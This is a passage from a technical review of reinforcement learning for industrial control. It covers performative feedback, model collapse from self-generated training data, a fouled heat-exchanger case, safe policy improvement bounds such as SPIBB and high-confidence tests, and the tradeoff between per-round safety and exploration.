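*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) criticizes the smoothness assumptions as hard to verify and drops them by drawing a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. The mixture can always become *locally* stable, meaning that no alternative looks better when judged on the states that the deployed policies visit. It may still not be *globally* stable, because an alternative would visit other states and might do better there. If transitions change in response to the policy, no algorithm that uses only records from the deployed policies can guarantee that it will completely close the gap between local and global stability.

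The analysis also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each episode, so it wouldn't cover tenants who buy a portable cooler in response to the past month.

### Plants that respond slowly

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allowed the response to depend on the population's previous condition as well as on the latest model. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, extended this to control:

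$$P_t=\mathcal P(\pi_t,P_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad r_t=\mathcal R(\pi_t,P_{t-1},r_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a building completes half of its remaining adjustment to a new policy each week. The adjustment is 50 per cent complete after one week and 94 per cent complete after four. Engineers who retrain after one week are optimising for a building that is still adjusting.

One remedy is delayed retraining, which keeps the same policy through several rounds of data collection before replacing it. Rank and colleagues also proposed a version that trains on records from all of those rounds. It needs fewer records from each round, and the saving is greatest when the plant changes slowly. The plant's dependence on its previous condition must stay below 1 for the plant to settle. If that dependence is 0.95 and there are four rounds between retrainings, their formula shows that this version can need only about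 27 per cent as many records per round as plain delayed retraining. In their simulations it also converged significantly faster than the alternatives. The drawback of delaying retraining on a plant is that a bad policy stays in place for longer.

### Aiming for the optimal policy

To find an optimal policy, engineers need to know how the plant's response changes with the policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this directly. Their algorithm shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and evaluates each shifted policy in the environment it produces. The difference in return gives a slope that includes the environment's response. The algorithm averages many such slopes and takes a small step toward higher return.

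They proved that this reaches a policy within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of optimal if the response is smooth and the training penalty is strong enough to dominate it. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$. Ignoring constants, $\epsilon=0.1$ requires 10,000 evaluations, which would take 27 years at one a day. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, and on a plant those states would include dangerous ones.

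In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) calculate the response from a differentiable model of how rewards and transitions depend on the policy. They split a policy's shortfall into the gain still available in the current environment and the gain from moving to a better environment. Retraining for stability pursues only the first. In simulation, their method earned higher returns than two methods that seek stability. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker because it allows an error of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is as large as the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

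Engineers who already know how a plant responds may not need either algorithm. If skipped flushing cycles cause deposits, the engineers can add a measurement related to the deposits to the state and make the look-ahead long enough to include the harm the deposits cause. Standard methods can then learn the plant's response as part of its ordinary dynamics.

### Models trained on their own outputs

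A different kind of feedback occurs when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed models that label data such as internet photographs. In each round, people add $m$ new labelled examples, the current model labels another $k$, and developers retrain on all the examples collected so far.

The result depends on *calibration*, which here means that a model's outputs reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and one third are doctors. If the model always picks the more likely label, it calls them all nurses, and the next dataset contains too many nurses. If it instead picks labels at random in the proportions it learned, the share of nurses stays at two thirds.

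Let $\delta$ be the largest bias that one training adds, and $b$ the bias that the dataset eventually reaches. The model's outputs then have a bias of at most $b+\delta$, and they make up a share $k/(m+k)$ of the new data. Setting $b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$ gives $b=k\delta/m$, so the model's own bias is at most

$$b+\delta=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta .$$

If the model labels half of the new data, the bias can at most double. If it labels 80 per cent, the bias can grow fivefold. Without fresh human labels, the bias can grow without limit.

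Taori and Hashimoto tested this on images, half of which were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another task, where the model was badly calibrated, 70 per cent of the people in certain activities were labelled female in the dataset. The first model labelled 90 per cent as female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97 per cent.

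Later work on *model collapse*, the decay of models trained on their own output, also finds that fresh data matter. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) shows that without an outside source of data, the outputs of an idealised model eventually shrink to a single value. In an experiment with image-style generative models, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the learned distribution stayed stable when 90 per cent of each round's data were fresh, but spread out when 10 per cent were.

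Keeping old data helps as well. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the error grows without limit if each round's generated data replace the old data, and that keeping everything almost surely prevents this. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates a bell-shaped distribution from all past data, real and generated, without knowing which is which. Its estimates converge to the truth exactly when

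$$\sum_{t}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty ,$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the real share of the new batch, $n_t$ the size of the batch and $N_{t+1}$ the total including it. Any constant real share is enough. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ is also enough, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is not. Convergence becomes slower once generated data make up more than half of each batch.

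### What carries over to a plant

In control, the plant produces the outcomes. When a policy sets a target of 9 °C, the building determines the humidity that follows. Each record therefore contains a fresh measurement, and a dynamics model trained only on measurements doesn't learn from its own output. The collapse theorems don't apply to such a model, though its data can still be too narrow.

The policy does, however, choose the actions. Suppose operators open a bypass valve in two of every three start-ups, for reasons the log doesn't record. A policy that imitates their most common action will open it every time. The next batch will contain no start-ups with the valve closed, and if engineers train only on recent data, the training set will no longer include that option.

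Software can also produce values that look like measurements. Many distillation columns have a *soft sensor*, a model that estimates the product's purity between laboratory tests. Suppose the laboratory supplies one value a day, the soft sensor supplies the other 23 hourly values, and engineers retrain the sensor on all of them. If each training adds a bias of up to 0.2 percentage points, the total bias could reach 24 times that, or 4.8 points, under Taori and Hashimoto's bound. It could be even larger, because their theorem assumes that the model's outputs don't affect its future inputs, but a controller that acts on the purity estimate changes the column's operation.

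This problem is easier to fix in a plant than on the internet, because engineers can record where each value came from. They can train the soft sensor only on laboratory results and keep estimates, filled gaps and simulated runs separate from measurements.

### Keeping or discarding old data

The theorems on model collapse support keeping the data from every round, but they assume that the source of the real data never changes. A plant does change, so whether to keep the old data depends on why the new data look different.

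If a new policy has only visited new states, all the records describe the same plant and engineers should keep them. The old records show what happens at settings the new policy avoids.

Under exogenous drift, old records can hide the change. Suppose a chiller needs 1 unit of electricity for a given amount of cooling for 24 months, and then a leak raises this to 1.2. An estimate that weights all records equally is 1.008 after one month of the leak, 1.067 after a year, and 1.1, halfway to the correct value, after two years.

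Training only on the latest month would give 1.2 on average. But that month contains a twenty-fifth of the records, so the random error would be about five times larger. It also covers only one season and one policy. If the model learned last August that 9 °C water fails on muggy afternoons, a policy trained only on winter data may return to 9 °C in June, repeating a mistake that earlier retraining had corrected.

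*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses retraining on only the latest data when a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an exogenous source and the rest responds to the deployed model. If the exogenous source is steady, a larger share of it makes retraining more stable, because less of the data reacts to the model. If the source changes, the total error grows with how far the stable model shifts over time. In a simulated credit-scoring task, purely exogenous data gave the best results when the source stayed fixed, but a larger exogenous share made results worse when the source jumped at random every round. Retraining on recent data therefore suits slow drift better than seasonal change, where a policy trained on spring data would be out of date when deployed for the summer.

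With performative change, records from earlier policies are the only direct evidence of how the plant responds to different policies. To use them, engineers need to know which policy was running when each record was made and how long it had been running.

Engineers have sensible options between keeping all the data and keeping only the latest batch. They can give recent records more weight while permanently keeping excitation tests and records of rare failures. After replacing a pump, they can discard the records that depend on the pump and keep those of the building's cooling load. They can also add the season, the feedstock grade or the time since cleaning to the model's inputs, so it can learn from old records without treating old conditions as current. Statistical guarantees usually assume that the plant stays the same, so the choice of data also affects whether they apply.

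### The fouled heat exchanger

The following constructed case shows how both choices can fail. A heat exchanger condenses vapour at 40 °C with cooling water that enters at 20 °C, and it must remove a constant 1,000 kilowatts. The controller adjusts the water flow to hold the vapour at 40 °C. Deposits slowly reduce the exchanger's *conductance*, the heat it transfers per degree of temperature difference. Let $K$ be the conductance and $C$ the water flow multiplied by the water's heat capacity. The heat removed is then

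$$Q=C\,(T_{\text{vapour}}-20)\,\big(1-e^{-K/C}\big).$$

The clean exchanger has a conductance of 100 kilowatts per degree. If pump power rises with the cube of the flow, and the flow itself doesn't affect the conductance, the plant behaves like this:

| Conductance, % of clean | Water flow, % of clean | Pump power, multiple of clean | Vapour temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 40 °C |
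| 80 | 124 | 1.9 | 40 °C |
| 70 | 156 | 3.8 | 40 °C |
| 60 | 254 | 16 | 40 °C |

At 50 per cent, no flow is large enough. Until the pump reaches its limit, the temperature and the heat removed both stay constant. Patil, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2022) point out that ordinary fouling monitors, which track the overall rate of heat transfer, fail when feedback control holds that rate constant.

At 70 per cent conductance, a model fitted to the clean exchanger would still reveal the fault, because it predicts a vapour temperature of 36 °C at 156 per cent flow, 4 degrees below the actual temperature. If the engineers retrain on the latest batch only, the fault becomes part of the new model's baseline. The model then predicts 40 °C at that flow, and the difference disappears. If they also measure the next policy's savings against the latest round, a 10 per cent cut in pump power looks like progress,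 although the pump still uses 3.4 times as much power as it did with clean tubes.

Keeping all the data can be worse. The log now has readings of 40 °C at flows of 100, 124 and 156 per cent. If it includes no measure of fouling, the simplest model that fits these records is that flow has no effect on temperature. A policy trained to save energy would then cut the flow back to 100 per cent, and the vapour in the fouled exchanger would rise to about 43.7 °C.

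Rerunning the old policy for a day would show that it also needs 156 per cent flow, so differences in which states the policies visit don't fully explain the change. Engineers would have to compare how fast deposits form under each policy after several cleanings to find out whether the learned policy speeds up the fouling.

Better measurements reveal the fault sooner. Patil and colleagues propose monitoring excess pressure drop along with heat load, because deposits narrow the passages. Engineers can feed the same measurements to the policy and keep the model of the clean exchanger as a reference that routine retraining never updates. The alarm should lead to cleaning or a lower load rather than compensation. *Supervisory Control for Resilient Chiller Plants Under Condenser Fouling* warns that a controller designed to maintain performance despite a fault may drive the equipment harder and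 damage it further, and its own method moves load from the fouled chiller to healthy ones.

Cleaning the tubes changes the plant again, this time within a day. A policy trained only on the fouled exchanger may start by requesting 156 per cent flow, which would cool the vapour to 36 °C. The engineers discarded the records that show how to run a clean exchanger.

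## Guarantees that must hold over many rounds

Engineers can't tell from predicted return whether a policy is safe to deploy, especially if the log has gaps or the plant has changed. With *safe policy improvement* methods, they choose a baseline and a permitted risk, then release a new policy only if the data show, at the matching level of confidence, that it performs no worse than the baseline.

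### Estimating a return from another policy's records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a policy would perform from data that a different policy recorded. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this with importance weighting. They give a recorded run more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose its actions. They rescale each run's return $R$ to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

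$$X=R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The average of $X$ over many runs estimates the new policy's return. It is right on average if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

Suppose the cooling plant sets its water temperature once a day. The old controller chooses at random, 6 °C on 80 per cent of days and 8 °C on the rest. The rescaled return is 0.5 on a 6 °C day and 0.6 on an 8 °C day, so the old controller averages 0.52. A new policy that chooses each setting half the time has weights of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted average of the old records is

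$$0.8\times0.625\times0.5+0.2\times2.5\times0.6=0.55,$$

which is exactly what the new policy would earn.

Real controllers make many decisions in a run, and the run's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the old controller chooses evenly between two settings and the new one prefers one of them by 60 to 40, each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. That average is about 1.5 after 10 decisions and about 80,000 after 288, or one every five minutes for a day, and a few rare days then dominate the estimate. Even 80,000 recorded days could leave a standard error close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) said that problems with particularly long runs, or with very different old and new policies, were not yet within reach.

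If the old controller is deterministic, it took every recorded action with probability 1, so no weight can exceed 1 and the estimate can't exceed the old controller's own average. This error is on the safe side, but it means that importance weighting can't certify any improvement from the logs of a fixed rule set, such as the one Luo and colleagues started with.

### From an estimate to a release test

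An estimate of 0.55 could be luck, so Thomas and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound, a number that the true return will exceed with probability at least $1-\delta$. The strictest of their three versions caps each weighted return at a value $c$, giving $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. For $n$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $Y_i$, the bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\;-\;s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\;-\;\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

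Capping limits the rare, huge values that would otherwise dominate the calculation. It can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. The other two versions are a t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve, and a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the records 2,000 times. Both need less data but can exceed the permitted error rate. On artificial data with a long tail like that of weighted returns, the strict bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent. The bootstrap was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

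In the cooling example, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.475 and never exceed 1.5. With $\delta=0.05$ and $c=1.5$, the strict bound needs about 2,640 days of test data to show that 0.55 beats 0.52, and the t-test needs about 680. Weather changes, which the example leaves out, would raise both figures.

The test runs must also be separate from those that engineers used to find the policy. Searching thousands of policies for one that passes on a given dataset will turn up policies that fit chance features of that dataset. In preliminary experiments, Thomas found that using the same data for both purposes made error rates much too high. The 2015 method therefore uses one fifth of the runs to search for a single candidate and tests it once on the other four fifths. The search favours policies that it predicts will pass. When data are scarce, the method can limit the search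 to mixtures of the initial policy and another one.

If the candidate's lower bound is below the baseline, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old controller stays in place. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict version could improve the policy with 900 runs, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures. All three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000 runs.

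### Repeating the test

The repeated version, Daedalus, keeps a list of the policies that have passed and always runs the one with the highest predicted return. After each batch of runs it tests a new candidate. The baseline stays fixed at the estimated performance of the initial policy. Whenever a new policy joins the list, Daedalus empties the test set, so it tests the next candidate on runs that were not used to select that candidate.

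The experiments used Daedalus2, a variant that never empties the test set. The extra test data make the bounds tighter, but the proof no longer applies once the policy has changed. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a small grid maze, on Mountain Car and on an advertising task built from a large company's data, with a permitted risk of 5 per cent per test. They found no wrongly approved policies in the maze or the advertising task, and an error rate below 0.6 per cent in Mountain Car. With 200 runs of Mountain Car, the t-test and bootstrap versions scored about 0.6 in a single round but between 0.7 and 0.86 over repeated rounds, because better policies collected data that were more informative about even better policies.

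The 2015 paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to

$$\Pr(\text{at least one approved policy is below the baseline})\ \le\ \min(1,\,k\delta).$$

The correction uses Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If errors in different rounds were independent, the probability of at least one error in $k$ rounds would be at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$, which is lower than Boole's bound of $k\delta$. Thomas left open whether the independence bound holds here, since the rounds share training data.

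| Tests | Bound at 5% per test | Bound if errors were independent | Risk per test for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 19% | 1.25% |
| 12 | 60% | 46% | 0.42% |
| 52 | 100% | 93% | 0.10% |

These are upper limits, and the error rates in the experiments were far lower. But $k$ counts every test, including those that return no policy. A team that tests a candidate every week and deploys two a year has 52 chances a year to approve a bad one.

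As Thomas points out, the 5 per cent limit still applies to any single round, including the latest. The figure that matters depends on the harm a bad round could do. If it only wastes electricity, the plant's owner may accept an average of at most 0.6 bad approvals in 12 tests. If one bad round could wreck a turbine, the owner needs to limit the risk across all rounds combined.

Lowering the risk per test takes relatively little extra data. The strict bound requires a number of runs proportional to $\ln(2/\delta)$, so lowering the risk from 5 to 0.42 per cent takes only 67 per cent more runs. If the number of rounds is unknown, engineers can allow a risk of $0.05/(k(k+1))$ in round $k$. These risks never add up to more than 5 per cent, and the twelfth test takes about 2.4 times as many runs as a single test at 5 per cent.

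Engineers may also want to check the same candidate repeatedly as data arrive. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* holds at every sample size at once, so it allows any number of checks. Engineers still need to divide the risk between candidates.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) builds the safeguard into training instead of testing the finished policy. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the best action whose count meets the threshold.

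Suppose the threshold is 50, the log contains 400 records of muggy afternoons, and the model rates 7 °C above 6 °C:

| Water temperature | Records | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 °C | 240 | 60% | 0% |
| 7 °C | 100 | 25% | 85% |
| 8 °C | 20 | 5% | 5% |

Even if the model gives 8 °C the highest value of all, the new policy can't use it more than the baseline did.

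With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big].$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat J$ is the return in a model fitted to the log. The model's predicted improvement, in square brackets, reduces the tolerated loss. The theorem requires a finite number of states and a known baseline that collected the data.

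To test SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting and examined the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. In a maze of 25 squares, ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the dataset contained only one or two examples of them, and ordinary learning relied on those examples. SPIBB's worst policies did at least as well as the baseline, except for slight losses when the threshold and the dataset were both very small. On random problems with 50 states and a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe. With a poor baseline, they were too cautious on small datasets.

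The researchers also built a neural version of SPIBB for a simulated helicopter. This version estimates counts from how similar situations are, and the theorem doesn't cover it. On average it did better than the baseline, while ordinary deep Q-learning did worse. With a threshold of at least 8, it also did better than the baseline in its worst 10 per cent of runs.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), including co-authors from Siemens, calculated how much data the guarantee needs. In their test problem, a boat with 25 possible positions and five actions should stay close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline scores 29.8, a random policy 20.7 and the best policy 43.1. They allowed a loss of 8 from the baseline, which would permit a policy barely better than random. Even so, if any predicted improvement is ignored,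 the formula requires about 2 million records of an action in a given position before the policy may change there. A plant that logs every five minutes would need about 20 years to collect that many, even if it stayed in one state and took one action the whole time. The threshold that worked best in their experiments was 7 records. SPIBB can therefore be useful in practice, but at such low thresholds the theorem gives no meaningful protection.

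Scholl and colleagues also disproved the guarantee of a later variant, Soft-SPIBB, which lets the policy change slightly even where data are scarce. The proof assumes that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In their counterexample, a state leads to $n$ others with equal probability. Each of those has about $1/n$ of the records, so uncertainty grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$. If $\gamma$ is above 0.71, two successor states are enough to violate the assumption.

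They repaired the method and proved a new guarantee. After a million recorded steps, the worst 1 per cent of the repaired method's policies averaged up to 35.4, against 29.5 for a slightly different baseline. The guaranteed value was only 21.5. An older Siemens method, DUIPI, gave a bound of 37.2 after 500,000 steps, or nearly five years of records taken every five minutes. That bound is useful, but it relies on approximations, including treating value estimates as normally distributed. None of the bounds failed in 10,000 runs.

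### How tolerated losses add up

SPIBB allows each new policy to be slightly worse than its baseline. If every new policy becomes the baseline for the next, the guarantee after $k$ rounds is only

$$J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0)-k\zeta .$$

Suppose the cooling plant uses 10 megawatt-hours a day and the tolerated loss is 0.1 megawatt-hours a day per round. After 12 rounds the plant may use 11.2, even though every policy met its guarantee. The chance that at least one guarantee fails also grows with each round.

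Comparing every policy with the original controller keeps the limit at 10.1 megawatt-hours but doesn't protect later gains. If the third policy cuts use to 9 megawatt-hours, a fourth that uses 10 still passes. Thomas and colleagues suggest that users could raise the baseline to the estimated performance of the best policy so far. But the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so later policies may fail the comparison with a baseline that no policy reached. Using the best policy's lower confidence bound instead would reduce this problem.

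SPIBB is hard to use with a fixed baseline because its theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data, and after a few rounds most of the log comes from the policies that replaced the baseline. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy instead, SPIBB still beat the other methods, but it was not completely safe with small datasets and low thresholds.

Limiting the total loss takes far more data than limiting the total risk. In the boat problem, dividing $\delta$ by 12 raises the required number of records by about 10 per cent, whereas dividing $\zeta$ by 12 multiplies that number by 144, because it is proportional to $1/\zeta^2$. For a plant that retrains often, a fixed baseline is therefore much more practical than a chain of baselines with ever smaller tolerances.

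### Conditions a plant may not meet

All these guarantees assume that the plant doesn't change between recording and deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it does, and Thomas lists slow drift between runs as an unsolved problem. A smaller $\delta$ doesn't help, because $\delta$ accounts only for chance variation in the data, not for the risk that a pump wears out. Performative change causes a similar problem, because records from before a deployment can't include the tenants' reaction to the new policy. A bound that was valid for the building before the deployment may therefore not hold afterward.

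Drift also affects the baseline. If wear raises the old controller's consumption from 10 to 10.7 megawatt-hours, a test against a baseline fixed at 10 may reject a policy that would save energy. After a major overhaul, the same baseline may be too easy to beat. Rerunning the old controller helps to detect drift and can also be used to update the baseline.

Importance weighting also needs the exact probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. Software can log this probability, but it is unknown when human operators chose the actions. Suppose engineers estimate that the old controller chose 8 °C on 10 per cent of days when the true figure is 20 per cent. In the earlier example, the weights become 0.56 and 5, and the estimated return rises from 0.55 to 0.82. More data would make the engineers more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

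Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB also performs much worse when engineers have to estimate the baseline's probabilities. Their own method trains without these probabilities. It changes the action only if the log contains enough examples of an alternative that seems at least as good as existing practice. Otherwise it defers to the old controller or the operators, so the plant has to keep them ready to act. The method's bounds depend on the required number of examples, not on the number of states and actions. Evaluating the finished policy still requires the behaviour policy, or a silent trial in which the new policy makes recommendations without controlling anything.

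The bounds treat runs as independent. A plant that never stops produces one long record, which engineers have to cut into runs, perhaps one for each day. The bounds then give thirty days from a single heatwave the same weight as thirty days from different summers, although the heatwave days are much less informative.

A policy's average measured performance can be biased when earlier results determine how much data it collects. Suppose a new policy is exactly as good as the old one, but each week's measurement comes out 1 megawatt-hour too good or too bad with equal probability. Engineers withdraw it after a bad first week and otherwise run it for a second. The logged average is −1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and +1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is −0.25. The average is biased even though each measurement is unbiased, because a good first week is averaged with a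 second week and a bad one is not.

Reusing test data can bias the test the other way. Suppose the first test set contains many dry days, so that a policy with warm water passes. That policy collects the next training data, which lead to another warm-water candidate, and the engineers test it on the same dry days. This can happen in Daedalus2, but Thomas expects the effect to be small, because old test data influence later candidates only through whether earlier candidates passed. The influence is much stronger if engineers train on the whole log every round and test on part of it. To keep the test valid, they need to hold back new runs each round. Once a test has led to a new policy, they can move its runs to the training set rather than waste them.

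### Choosing between policies offline

Engineers usually train many versions of a policy and can deploy only one or two. *NeoRL*, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, tests how well engineers can choose among them from records alone. The benchmark's 52 tasks include finance, building energy and the industrial simulator of Hein and colleagues. Its data come mainly from policies that nearly always take their preferred action, as in a cautiously run plant, whereas most earlier benchmarks used data with plenty of exploration.

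The researchers selected the best version of each method by running every version in the simulator, which plant operators can't do. Even with this advantage, six offline methods failed to beat plain imitation of the data in 152 of 312 comparisons. Only conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, was significantly better than imitation. BREMEN, the method of Matsushima and colleagues, did poorly on the industrial simulator.

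They then selected policies using only a separate set of records. They scored each policy with a form of importance weighting and with fitted Q evaluation, which learns a policy's action values from the log. Under both methods, the existing controller and plain imitation had the best average ranks, ahead of every offline method. With fitted Q evaluation, conservative Q-learning's average rank worsened from 2.19 to 4.35. It could still produce good policies, but the evaluation methods often failed to identify them. They sometimes gave very different scores to equally bad policies, or similar scores to policies of very different quality.

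NeoRL tested rankings, not confidence bounds, so these results don't contradict any guarantee. They suggest that on narrow data, a valid release test would often have to return no policy. More data of the same kind may not help much, since most of the methods did no better with 10,000 runs than with 1,000. Even 1,000 runs may be unrealistic. Qin and colleagues give the example of a city's power network, which logs only 52 week-long runs a year. At that rate, collecting the 900 runs that the strict test needed in Mountain Car would take about 17 years.

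### Extending the guarantees to neural networks

SPIBB's theorem counts visits to each state, but a controller with 50 continuous sensor readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, replace the counts with a neural model's average prediction error under the current policy. They also limit how much the new policy may raise the probability of any action. If $D$ is the largest ratio of new to old probability, $D$ must be below $1/\gamma$. The real improvement is then at least the improvement in the model minus

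$$\zeta=\bar T\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K\,L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$\bar T$ is the average length of a run, $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and $K$ reflects how strongly errors in the predicted state affect the return.

This is an advance because engineers can estimate average errors even when there are too many states to count. But with a discount factor of 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1 per cent in one update. Suppose the largest increase is half a per cent, a run has 288 steps, and the model predicts every next state perfectly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's average reward error is 0.01, $\zeta$ is about 870, although the highest possible return is below 100. Reducing that error to 0.0001 lowers $\zeta$ to about 9, but a policy that has changed so little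 is unlikely to improve by that much.

In tests on 57 Atari games with added randomness, the resulting algorithm scored better overall than PPO, a standard online method. It discourages large policy changes without forbidding them, so the theorem doesn't fully cover it. It also learned from a constant supply of new data, whereas a plant in the deploy-and-retrain cycle must train each policy from a fixed log. An appendix adds a version of the theorem with confidence bounds. The guarantee covers a single update, so $\zeta$ adds up over many rounds, just as SPIBB's tolerated loss does.

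## Collecting data that are both safe and useful

A policy that barely changes the old controller can pass a release test easily, but it adds almost nothing new to the log. In 2019, Laroche and Tachet des Combes argued that safety in every round can therefore prevent long-term improvement.

### The argument against caution in every round

Their argument has four steps:

1. Owners want the highest total return over all rounds, and the next round is only a small part of it.
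2. The policy that runs in one round determines how informative the data for later rounds will be.
3. Safe training methods reject exploratory policies, even when their data would be valuable.
4. A method that is safe in every round may therefore never collect the data that would reveal the best policy.

They add a premise that most work on the cycle leaves out, which is that a policy also affects how much data the next round will bring. Their examples are services for people, such as dialogue systems, where users who had a bad experience may not return. Let $\kappa_b$ be the number of users in round $b$ and $\hat\rho_b$ their average return. Each user brings $\hat g_b$ users to the next round on average, counting themselves if they come back. After $B$ rounds, the total return is

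$$J=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\kappa_b\,\hat\rho_b,\qquad \kappa_b=\kappa_0\prod_{j=0}^{b-1}\hat g_j .$$

Laroche and Tachet des Combes assume that the number of users each person brings depends only on that person's latest experience, and that the policies eventually converge. If that number averages less than 1 in the limit, the users die out and data collection stops. If it averages more than 1, the number of users either grows geometrically or, by chance, still falls to zero.

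Suppose each user has a 55 per cent chance of bringing two users and a 45 per cent chance of bringing none, an average of 1.1. A service that starts with one user will eventually lose everyone with probability $0.45/0.55$, or 82 per cent. The probability falls to 13 per cent with 10 users and to about two in a billion with 100. A small service should therefore protect the users it has, while a large one can risk losing a few to try a policy that might raise the average.

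Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore advise running two or more policies side by side, including a safe one from an earlier round, and adjusting the amount of risk as the data come in, rather than favoring caution or boldness in general. Their short paper gives no proofs or experiments for its results.

### Which premises fit a plant

The premise about data quality fits an industrial plant well. The cooling controller showed this when it underestimated how well 8 °C would work and so never tried it.

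The premise about the quantity of data mostly doesn't fit industrial control. A chiller logs the same number of records a day under any policy. In the model, this corresponds to every user bringing exactly one user, a special case in which the theorem only rules out geometric growth. The model better fits a company that sells controllers for many buildings, because satisfied owners may install the controller elsewhere and dissatisfied ones may remove it. But one owner might remove it from forty buildings after a single failure, whereas the model assumes each user reacts only to their own experience.

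Whether the long run matters depends on the plant. Exploration gives up some performance now to improve control later, so it is less useful if the chiller is due for replacement next year or if drift soon makes the findings out of date.

The argument's weakest premise for industrial use is that the return measures all harm. The model keeps the return of each run between −1 and 1, so enough good runs can make up for a bad one. The harm from wrecking a turbine has no such limit, and the wreck also ends the data collection. The argument therefore supports exploration only where engineers have ruled out severe damage by other means.

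Their advice to run several policies is easy to adapt. A plant with one chiller can't run two policies at once, but it can alternate between them from day to day, as Luo and colleagues did. An owner of many similar plants can run different policies in parallel.

### The minimum number of deployments

Even a method that explores freely may need many deployments. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a method's *deployment complexity* as the number of deployments, $K$, after which it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each deployment collects at most $N$ runs, where $N$ must be fixed in advance and may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without the polynomial limit, one deployment would be enough in theory, because it could try an exponentially large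 mixture of policies.

They analysed problems in which $d$ known features of each state and action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, through weights that the learner has to find. For runs of $H$ steps, the hardest such problems require

$$K=\Omega(dH)\ \text{ with deterministic policies},\qquad K=\Omega\!\left(\frac{H}{\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil}\right)\ \text{ with any policies},$$

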